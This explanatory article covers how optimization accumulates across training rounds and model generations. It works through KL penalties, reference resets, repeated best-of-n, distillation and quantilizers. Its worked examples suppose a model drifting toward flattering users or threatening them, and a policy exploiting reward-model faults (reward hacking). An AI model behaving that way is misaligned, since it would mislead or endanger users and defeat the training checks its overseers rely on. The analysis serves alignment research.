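# Cumulative optimization across training rounds and model generations

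## How models come to be trained on their predecessors

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict human writing. Developers then train them further in many rounds, and much of the data for those rounds comes from language models: answers the model in training has just produced, scores another model assigns, and worked examples from an earlier product. Once an assistant is ready, it helps make the training data for the next one. Cumulative optimization is the total effect of this selection across the training rounds of one model and across successive models. It matters to the debate about AI risk because some reassuring arguments depend on trained models staying close to human text, but the usual measure of closeness only compares a model with a recent earlier model.

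### One assistant, stage by stage

Most companies publish at most an outline of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 family is a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a version with 32 billion parameters. The model was first trained only to predict the next token, on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from crawled web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources. This kind of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained on preferences or rewards. Two shorter stages of text prediction followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data (mid-training) and one on long documents. The three stages together took about 47 days.

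Even at this stage, the training data is not purely human-written, because the mid-training mix deliberately includes instruction data and "thinking traces", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The base model should therefore be distinguished from the human-data prior, which is the distribution of outputs that a model trained only on human-written text would give. The two were practically the same for a base model from 2019, but they may differ for a recent one, and any difference would have to be measured.

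From here on it helps to think of the model as a policy, that is, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which further training reshapes. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers pair prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses; *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, stresses that this changes all of the model's parameters. Human writers once supplied most of those responses. Olmo 3's set includes synthetic examples with long thinking traces. Synthetic data, as Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, defines it, is any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. (Lambert also worked on Olmo 3.)

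Developers next train the model on preferences. In the classic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues say fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine days.

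Rejection sampling is cruder but achieves much of the same effect. Developers draw several responses to each prompt, keep those that score well and fine-tune the policy on them. Keeping only the highest-reward response out of n is called best-of-n. The fine-tuning step simply imitates the selected responses, so all the optimization comes from the selection.

Each training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for a one-billion-parameter model from the preceding family, OLMo 2. Pretraining ended at step 1,907,359 and was followed by mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two stages of reinforcement learning, in that order.

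### How far a policy has moved

Reward models are imperfect, and a policy optimized against them without constraint ends up producing strange outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. The standard remedy is to penalize the policy for diverging from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model. Lambert says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a previous checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

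The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x and possible responses y, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

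Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one plain and one flattering, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises the policy's probability of the flattering one to 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also depends on how rare the response was under the reference. If the reference had given the flattering response a probability of only 0.01, raising it to 0.5 would have produced a divergence of 1.61 nats. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so there are too many possible responses to sum over, and developers estimate the divergence from the policy's own samples.

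The KL-penalized objective sets reward against divergence:

maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This operation is called exponential tilting. In the example, suppose the flattering response has a reward of 1, the plain one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.455. Tilting multiplies the flattering response's odds by nine, which gives the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 above. The policy's expected reward is 0.9 and its divergence penalty is 0.168, for a net of 0.732. Flattering every time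 would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty to 0.315, for a net of 0.685, so the penalty keeps the optimal policy from always flattering.

Under this formula, a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Human writing enters the formula only through what the reference model retains of it.

The strength of the KL penalty varies a good deal. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β to reach it. Later practice settled on a small fixed coefficient (0.01 in the OLMo 2 run above) or no penalty. The Chinese open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without one. Their developers instead limit the gap between the policy they are updating and the slightly older version that generated the current batch of responses. This keeps long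 training runs stable but doesn't tie the policy to a fixed earlier version.

### What the finished assistant supplies

An assistant that has been through all these stages can produce training material for its makers. Language models now write new prompts, draft responses, label preferences and verify answers. Lambert dates this change to the GPT-4 class of models, because earlier ones were too unreliable to generate or supervise data. Developers use models largely because they are cheaper. He estimates that one item of human preference data costs a dollar to ten dollars or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. But by his account, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and benchmarks still need human grounding.

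Some companies say openly that they train models on the output of earlier ones. Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. In its January 2026 account of that document, Anthropic says that Claude writes synthetic conversations and responses and ranks possible responses, and that all of this can be used to train future versions of Claude. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* similarly describes model-generated responses being reused as fine-tuning data.

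Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Strictly, the term means that a student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, but in everyday usage the student simply trains on text that a stronger model wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. It adds that distillation cannot directly advance the best models because it needs a teacher that already exists. This limit is weakened by the fact that a model can teach itself. In a method Lambert describes, the teacher is the same model with a hint added to its context, and the student learns to match the teacher without the hint.

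*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines several of these roles in a single recipe. The developers first train specialists for separate domains, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks that no program can check they do without a separate reward model. The policy itself grades the responses, against written rubrics and with only a small set of human annotations. Then they merge more than ten specialists into one student by minimizing

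Σ_i w_i · KL(π ‖ π_Ei)

where π_Ei is the i-th specialist and w_i its weight. The divergence is the same one that served as a restraint in the KL-penalized objective. But the reward term has gone, and in place of the reference stand models that reinforcement learning has already shaped. A low divergence here means that the student has absorbed the earlier optimization.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, for supervised fine-tuning of the K2-Horizon models, the developers relied mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in its series, and on Kimi K3, which generated both the tasks and the worked attempts at them. The K2-Horizon models therefore learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had learned from specialist models that were themselves trained on rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and those specialists all belong to a different family from K2-Horizon. Three of the five model sizes that received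 this fine-tuning did so after reinforcement learning, so the order of stages used for Olmo 3 is only one possibility.

Predecessors can also influence earlier stages of training. *ReMiT* (2026) uses a model that has been through reinforcement learning to guide the mid-training of a base model. Compared with a model that has only been fine-tuned, the guiding model assigns much higher probability to connectives such as "First", "But" and "So", which link the steps of reasoning. Rewards therefore help determine what the base model learns, even though it has not been through reinforcement learning itself.

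### Steps, rounds and generations

Optimization accumulates on three time scales, and the restraints differ from one to the next.

The smallest unit of optimization is the gradient step, which adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score on one batch of data. A long run contains a million or more of these steps. At this scale, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 limit how far the model drifts from the version that generated the batch.

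A round is one cycle of sampling, scoring or selecting, and training within the making of a single model. The KL penalty applies during these rounds and limits how far the policy moves from a reference model. If the reference stays frozen through every round, the penalty covers all the change since that model. Developers may also replace the reference with the current policy between rounds (a reference reset), and then the penalty covers only the change since the last reset.

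A generation is a new model trained partly on the outputs or judgements of an earlier one. None of the objectives above measures the distance between generations, or between any generation and the human-data prior. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text amounts to minimizing a divergence from the teacher, so if anything it pulls the new model towards its predecessor. The new model may start from fresh weights and train on trillions of tokens of human writing, which brings it back towards the human-data prior, but it is then trained on its predecessor's outputs or judgements.

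### Short steps and long paths

Goodhart's law holds that a proxy stops tracking its target when it is optimized hard enough. In language-model training, the proxy reward is whatever training optimizes, such as a reward model's score. Researchers compare it with a gold reward, which is a better stand-in for what people want. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that the same thing will happen in systems that are optimized far more heavily.

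One reply is that real training does not optimize that hard. The policy begins as a model of human text, the penalty grows with every nat of divergence from the reference model, and tilting can only reweight responses that already have some probability under the reference. Even without a penalty, policies that learn from their own samples seem to favour nearby solutions. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to where it started. On this view, an assistant is an imitator of human writing with a modest tilt, and training does not reach the bizarre outputs on which proxy and target diverge.

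The objection to this reply is that many small steps can still take a policy far from where it started. A penalty for diverging from a reference policy limits the total drift only if the reference stays fixed, and some recipes change it deliberately. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that handle both images and text in three stages, from easy to hard, and makes each stage's final policy the reference for the next, so the penalty returns to zero at the start of each stage. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a distant initial reference would hold the policy back. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) starts from the same rule, in which the policy of round t becomes the reference for round t + 1, but treats it as a hazard, because if noisy preference data has distorted the policy in one round, the next round measures divergence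 from the distorted version. Whether updating the reference is desirable therefore depends on whether the policy was moving in a good direction.

So far this doubt is only a possibility. Small steps can cancel out or circle back, and fresh human data can pull a policy back. Lambert judges that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. Distance from human text is also not harmful in itself, since a correct proof is still correct in a style no mathematician would use. The questions are how far the steps add up over rounds and generations, and what a limit of a few nats guarantees when the reference model is itself the product of earlier optimization.

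## How selection adds up over rounds

In an idealized model of this process, each round's student learns to match the distribution of its teacher's selected outputs exactly, then becomes the teacher for the next round. In the simplest case, with a single prompt and a fixed reward, many rounds of mild selection are equivalent to one round of severe selection on the original model. The KL divergence between the final policy and the original is usually larger than the sum of the divergences from the separate rounds.

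### Repeated best-of-n

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the original model has a reward of at most t. The response that best-of-n keeps scores at most t only if all n draws do, and the draws are independent, so the probability is F(t)ⁿ. A student that copies the selection exactly now has Fⁿ as its own distribution of rewards. Selecting from the student's responses raises this to the power n again, which gives F to the power n². After k rounds,

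F_k(t) = F(t)^(n^k)

so k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-(n^k). In the earlier example with a plain and a flattering response, each with a probability of 0.5, best-of-4 returns the plain response only if all four draws are plain, which has a probability of 1/16. After a second round the probability is (1/16)⁴, or 1 in 65,536. A single best-of-16 gives the same figure.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this rule. They train a policy to match the best-of-n distribution of an "anchor", an earlier copy of the policy that they periodically replace with the current one. This lets them keep n as low as 2. Choosing a large n at the start would take a lot of compute, and they would need to know in advance how strongly they could select on the reward model's scores before overoptimization set in. Five rounds of best-of-4 reach the same distribution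 as selecting directly from 1,024 responses, but they take four draws per training example in each round instead of 1,024 draws for every response kept.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model has a simple formula if no two responses share a reward and each response is very unlikely on its own. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show, selection then multiplies the probability of a response by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is taken at that response's reward. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln F. That average works out at −1/n, so

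KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. Five such rounds add up to 3.2 nats. But the policy after five rounds is the best-of-1024 policy, and its divergence from the original is ln 1024 − 1023/1024, or about 5.9 nats.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single n | Sum of the rounds' divergences (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) | Chance of beating an original response |
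|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The last column uses the win rate n/(n + 1), which Gui and colleagues derive under the same conditions.

The sum of the per-round divergences is smaller than the total divergence because the two are averaged over different responses. For any single response, the log-ratio between the final policy and the original is exactly the sum of the log-ratios from each round. But the round-one divergence averages the first round's log-ratio over responses from the round-one policy, while the total divergence averages it over responses from the final policy, which are mostly ones that round one already strongly favoured. The first round therefore contributes 1.38 nats to the total divergence instead of 0.64. Only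 the last round contributes the same amount to the sum and to the total divergence.

Smaller steps make the discrepancy larger. Ten rounds of best-of-2 also lead to best-of-1024, but each round moves the model only 0.19 nats from the previous one, so the steps sum to 1.9 nats while the distance from the starting model is still 5.9 nats.

### Repeated tilting

Exponential tilting follows a similar rule. If the result of each round becomes the reference for the next, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is

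π_k(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( k·r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where π_0 is the original model. This is exactly the policy that one round from π_0 would produce with β/k in place of β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the rule for reference resets. Ten rounds at a cautious β = 2 are therefore one round at β = 0.2.

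If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add:

π_k(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2 + … + r_k/β_k ) / Z(x)

In this ideal case, the order of the rounds doesn't matter. A response gains probability if its total weighted reward is high, even if it never had the highest reward in any round.

Best-of-n is tilting with a changing reward. Sessa and colleagues show that it solves the KL-penalized problem with β = 1/(n − 1) and a reward of ln F, the logarithm of the response's quantile, apart from a small correction for repeated responses. The quantile is relative to the current policy, so a response that was better than 90% of the original model's outputs is better than only about 66% of outputs after one round of best-of-4. Five rounds of best-of-4 add exponents of 3, 12, 48, 192 and 768 to F as measured on the original model. These sum to 1,023, the exponent for a single round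 of best-of-1024.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of rewards, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect, whereas in tilting it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this insensitivity to scale makes best-of-n more robust against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits faults in the reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n achieves optimal win rates if n is well tuned and the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses well, but they also find that reward hacking can still occur when n is large. Repeating a round of best-of-n raises the effective n, so a value tuned for one round may be too large for several.

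### Why the square root adds

Suppose the rewards of the original model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Tilting this distribution by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by 1/β and leaves its variance unchanged. With β = 2, the shift is 0.5. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so one round produces a KL divergence of 0.5²/2, or 0.125 nats. The divergence between the policies is the same as between their reward distributions, because tilting changes a response's probability only through its reward.

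Ten rounds shift the mean by 5. The divergence from the original is 5²/2, or 12.5 nats, which is ten times the sum of the individual rounds' divergences (1.25 nats).

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance here, and every round moves in the same direction, so the square roots of the KL divergences add. Each round's square root is about 0.354, so ten rounds total 3.54, which gives a KL divergence of 12.5. Adding the KL divergences directly would give 1.25. That would be correct if each round moved at right angles to all the others, as happens when the rewards of different rounds are independent of one another.

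The sum can therefore be made arbitrarily small. At β = 20, a hundred rounds of 0.00125 nats each add up to only 0.125 nats, yet the final model is 12.5 nats from the starting one.

The difference shows up in the reward too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) relates the reward a policy can gain within a given KL divergence to how often the reference produces exceptionally high rewards (the tail of its reward distribution). If those rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, any policy can gain at most the square root of twice the divergence, which is 1.58 for a policy within 1.25 nats of the original model. The ten rounds gain 5, a level that the original model would exceed about once in 3.5 million responses.

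Because small divergences can add up over many rounds, a log of small per-round divergences is poor evidence that the total is small.

### What limits the total

The normal distribution is close to a worst case, since its variance never shrinks and there is always a better response to move towards. Most real tasks have a maximum reward. In the plain-and-flattering example, with β = 0.455, each round of tilting multiplies the odds of flattery by nine, so its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then 0.988, then 0.9986. A small round of tilting raises the average reward by roughly the variance of the reward divided by β, and that variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 to 0.012 as nearly all the policy's responses become flattering. The KL divergence between the policies before and after the second round is only 0.066 nats. After two rounds, the divergence from the starting policy is 0.63 nats, while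 the divergences of the two individual rounds add up to 0.43.

That total can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many rounds follow. In general, the limit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to the top-scoring responses. If the reward is whether a math answer is correct, and the original model was right 1% of the time, the limit is 4.6 nats. At that limit the model always answers correctly, so further selection on correctness changes nothing. In the ideal case, the correct answers keep the same relative proportions they had in the original model.

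The best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, does not account for this ceiling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have used it as the exact value. In the paper's example, which also has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence for n = 4 is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For n = 1,024, the formula gives 5.9, but the true divergence is still below ln 2.

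Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. At n = 1,024, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response has a probability above about one in 21 million. A typical paragraph of free text is far less likely than that, but a stock refusal may not be, and a one-word answer certainly isn't. So the figure of 5.9 nats is reasonable for essays but badly wrong for multiple-choice questions. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the original model's probability for the selected response and follows the true divergence much more closely.

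The average reward can level off while the divergence keeps growing. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward after each round of best-of-4 equals the win rate in the last column of the table. The first round raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. The fifth raises it by only 0.003 but adds 1.4 nats of divergence from the original policy. A developer watching only the average reward would think training had almost stopped, even though the outputs were still changing.

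Developers can also impose a limit by keeping the original model as the reference in every round. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a setting that determines what the whole series of rounds optimizes. The series optimizes the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model if the reference stays fixed, and the reward alone if the reference is updated every round.

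*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated best-of-n with and without mixing the original reference policy back in. It proves that without mixing, the series of policies converges to one that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the reward is fixed, that policy gives only top-scoring responses. With suitable mixing, the series converges to a compromise between beating other policies and staying close to the original.

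For tilting, suppose each round starts from a blend that averages the log-probabilities of the current policy and the original, with 90% of the weight on the current policy. Each round then keeps 90% of the accumulated exponent and adds one new r/β, so the exponent approaches 10·r/β but never exceeds it. In the normal example, the distance approaches 12.5 nats as the rounds continue, which is the distance that ten unmixed rounds cover.

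*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a related result for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. When the penalty keeps the original reference, each round's probability of success is a fixed function of the previous round's probability and the reference's. If the sequence of probabilities converges, its limit is a value that this function leaves unchanged.

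### Imperfect students and changing prompts

In practice, a student model doesn't copy its teacher exactly. Gui and colleagues first tried the obvious method of fine-tuning a model on best-of-n samples. With unlimited data this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution, but in their experiments it improved only marginally on the original model. They got much better results with a method that also used the worst of the n responses.

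A weak student can greatly reduce the total selection, because shortfalls compound too. If five rounds of best-of-4 each achieve only what an exact best-of-2 would, the result is best-of-32 instead of best-of-1024, and the divergence is 2.5 nats instead of 5.9. So an outsider who knows only how many responses were drawn in each round can infer little about how much selection the model has absorbed.

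Distillation can also be stopped early on purpose. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes repeatedly distilling Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with only 10 distillation steps per batch, down from 16 or 32 in earlier experiments. The student did not fully fit its teacher in the first batch, but the paper reports better performance in the long run. A control that kept training the teacher without distillation had difficulty improving steadily, which the paper suggests may have been due to accumulating errors.

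Ackermann and colleagues tested the tilting rule more directly. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. One run kept the original reference and a β of 0.06. The other used a β of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so five rounds should be equivalent to the first run. At step 1,200, where they expected the runs to match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

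The rule was partly right. It predicted the proxy reward roughly, but the runs earned different gold rewards, so they must have ended at different policies. The rule describes the exact solution of each round's problem, which a neural network trained for a limited number of steps may not reach. Many policies can have the same average proxy reward, and the path of training affects which one the model ends up with. The path with resets was better in this experiment, which suggests that the total amount of selection isn't a reliable measure of harm.

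The rules are also harder to apply when prompts change between rounds, because both cover one prompt at a time. Suppose a developer divides the prompts into ten groups and trains on a different group in each of ten rounds, with normal rewards and β = 2 as before. If training on one prompt had no effect on the others, the model's output distribution for each prompt would be tilted once and end 0.125 nats from where it started. If every round affected all prompts equally, the distance would be 12.5 nats. Fine-tuning does generalize across prompts, so the actual distance lies somewhere between these figures, but the composition rules cannot determine where. A developer would have to measure it by comparing the final model with the original on prompts of each kind.

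Loops that train each new model on selected outputs of the previous one differ from the ideal case in another way, because they may also mix new human-written text into the training data.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The rule for changing rewards also shows what happens to mistakes in the reward. Write the reward in round j as g + e_j, where g is the gold reward and e_j is that round's error. After k rounds at the same β, the exponent is

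( k·g + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k ) / β

This is the same as one round at β/k with the average of the k rewards. Averaging doesn't reduce an error common to all rounds, so that error grows in step with the gold reward. Independent errors sometimes favour a response and sometimes count against it, so their sum typically grows with the square root of k, more slowly than the gold reward.

This example again uses ten rounds at β = 2, and assumes that the gold reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. If the error is the same in every round, the final policy has gained 5 standard deviations in both gold reward and error. It is 25 nats from the original policy, and half of that distance is due to the error. If each round has a fresh, independent error, the gain in gold reward is still 5 standard deviations, but the policy has moved only half a standard deviation in the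 direction of each of the ten errors. It is then 13.75 nats from the original, and the errors account for 1.25 of those nats.

The gold reward rises by the same amount in both cases. A shared error adds divergence without improving the responses, but it lowers the gold reward only if the responses it makes more likely tend to be worse. For example, a reward model that scores long answers higher may do no harm until the extra length starts to replace substance.

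In reinforcement learning, *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that repeated KL-penalized updates implicitly average the learner's successive q-values, which are its estimates of how much reward will follow from an action. The estimation errors are averaged too, instead of accumulating. On this account, a penalty against the most recent policy helps even though it doesn't limit the total distance the policy moves.

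The benefit depends on the errors being different. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) points out that they cancel in the long run only under specific conditions, for instance if each new error is zero on average given the ones before it. Errors also tend to be largest early in training, when equal weighting does the most damage. The paper proposes a stronger KL penalty in rounds with large errors. In the formula for changing rewards, this means a larger β_j, which gives that round's reward less weight in the final sum.

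*StaQ* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the errors are independent in practice. Developers often reuse the network from one round to estimate values in the next, and the training data of successive rounds overlap. Averaging still helped in a small test in simple environments. As the rounds went on, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error. Language-model training has the same sources of correlation and often a stronger one, the reward model. If a developer uses one frozen reward model throughout, as Ackermann and colleagues did, its error on a given response is the same in every round, and averaging cannot reduce it.

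## What a KL limit guarantees once the reference has moved

Developers rely on KL limits to contain reward errors that averaging can't remove, because a limit restricts how far the policy can move from the reference, whatever behaviour is rewarded. But even under a small limit, rare behaviour can become much more common, and the possible increase grows quickly once the optimized policy becomes the new reference.

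### One nat from a fixed reference

Suppose the reference model threatens the user in one response out of a million. Let p be that probability, and let q be the probability of a threat under the policy. Sorting all responses into two classes, threats and everything else, can lower the divergence between the two models but never raise it. A policy within κ nats of the reference must therefore satisfy

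q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ] ≤ κ

With a limit of 1 nat, q can be at most 0.0951, so a one-in-a-million event can happen in about 9.5% of responses. At that q, the threats contribute 0.0951 × ln(95,100), or 1.090 nats, and everything else contributes −0.090. The log ratio for each threat is about 11.5 nats, but the average is only 1 nat because fewer than one response in ten is a threat.

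Exponential tilting with β at about 0.087 reaches this bound if the reward is 1 for a threat and 0 for anything else. An ordinary reward spreads the divergence over many changes of style and content, so 9.5% is the worst case the limit allows, not a forecast. The danger is greatest when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare responses get enormous scores.

The training objective also averages the divergence over prompts, so a policy that always threatened the user on 1% of prompts and matched the reference on the rest would have an average divergence of only 0.14 nats.

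### Another nat after a reset

Now make this policy the reference and allow one more nat. With p = 0.0951, the largest possible q is 0.678:

0.678 × ln(0.678/0.0951) + 0.322 × ln(0.322/0.905) = 1.333 − 0.333 = 1.000

The threat can now appear in about 68% of responses. The divergence from the original model is

0.678 × ln(0.678/0.000001) + 0.322 × ln(0.322/0.999999) = 9.11 − 0.36 ≈ 8.7 nats

If the original model had stayed the reference, a limit of 2 nats would have allowed threats in only 18% of responses. With a moving reference, a third one-nat round could make threats certain, which would put the model 13.8 nats from the original.

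The second round achieves so much because threats are no longer rare. The first round had to multiply the odds of a threat by about 105,000, while the second had to multiply them by only 20. As with repeated best-of-n, the first round accounts for most of the total divergence, 7.7 of the 8.7 nats.

| Probability under the original model | Highest after one nat | Highest after a reset and another nat | Divergence from the original (nats) |
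|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 88% | 5.7 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 68% | 8.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 53% | 13.9 |

Making the event a million times rarer only about halves the probability it can reach in the first round. The values in the last column have no upper limit, because two steps of 1 nat each can end any number of nats from the start if the event was rare enough initially.

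### Why the divergences don't add

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the total distance through a third. Two small steps in KL can therefore add up to a large one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give an extreme example with a policy that people trust, a base policy that approximates it, and a proposed policy. For any positive ε, the proposed and trusted policies can both be within ε nats of the base policy while the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite.

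The proof uses a single yes-or-no action. The trusted policy never takes it, and the base and proposed policies take it with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). The proposed policy is identical to the base policy, so the divergence between them is zero. The trusted policy's divergence from the base is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the proposed policy sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

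Both small divergences in this example are measured from the base policy, but in a series of training rounds each policy is compared with the one before it. An action that has zero probability at the start still stays at zero. This constraint rules out very little in practice, because language models give almost every string some positive probability.

The example is closer to the relation between human writers, a base model and the policy trained from it. Pretraining keeps the writers' divergence from the base model small, and the KL penalty keeps the policy's divergence from the base model small, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the writers.

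### Limits that do compose

A cap on probability ratios gives a much better guarantee across rounds than a KL limit does. If no response may become more than M times as likely in a round, then after k rounds no response can be more than M^k times as likely as it was under the original model.

With M = e, or about 2.72, the KL divergence in each round can't exceed 1 nat, since the average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one. But the probability of the one-in-a-million threat can rise only to 2.7 in a million after one round and 7.4 in a million after two. It would take at least 14 rounds for the threat to become certain.

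Best-of-n has a cap of this kind. It returns a response only if that response is among the n draws, so it can't make any response more than n times as likely. Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore have a cap of 1,024, even if developers change the reward between rounds, and the threat's probability stays at or below about one in a thousand. Exponential tilting also has a cap if the reward is bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is exp(1/β), which is about 1.65 at β = 2. At β = 0.01 it is about 2.7 × 10^43, which is too large to offer any useful protection.

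Jessica Taylor proposed an AI agent called a quantilizer that relies on such a cap. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction f of a base distribution, which could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as in the base distribution. If the utility function overlooks some harm, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

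Carey adds that the guarantee holds if actions can be much worse than the utility function indicates, but only slightly better. Otherwise, the base distribution might look acceptable on average because a few large hidden benefits offset serious hidden harms, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the harms. If neither the hidden benefits nor the hidden harms are limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

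Quantilizers compose like other ratio caps. If a 0.1-quantilizer becomes the base distribution for a second 0.1-quantilizer with the same ranking, the second picks from the top 1% of the original distribution, and the bound on expected harm rises from ten times the original distribution's expected harm to a hundred times.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where one agent makes many decisions. Unlike the case of a moving reference, the base distribution need not change, but the factors can still multiply. Over ten separate decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as the base distribution does.

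Ratio caps are hard to check in a neural network, because they must hold for every possible response, including those that never appear in testing. Carey's networks only approximated the quantilized distribution. They still earned more true reward than conventional reinforcement learning agents in all three simulated environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, with f = 0.01. An average log-ratio is easier to estimate from samples, which is one practical reason to use KL divergence.

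The two kinds of limit can be combined. If the reference makes no response more than M times as likely as the original model did, then a policy within κ nats of the reference is within κ + ln M nats of the original. A policy within 1 nat of a best-of-1024 reference is therefore at most 7.9 nats from the original model. This guarantee is loose, since the probability of the threat could still rise from one in a million under the original model to about one in a thousand under the reference, and then to 22% under the policy.

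### When the reference only imitates people

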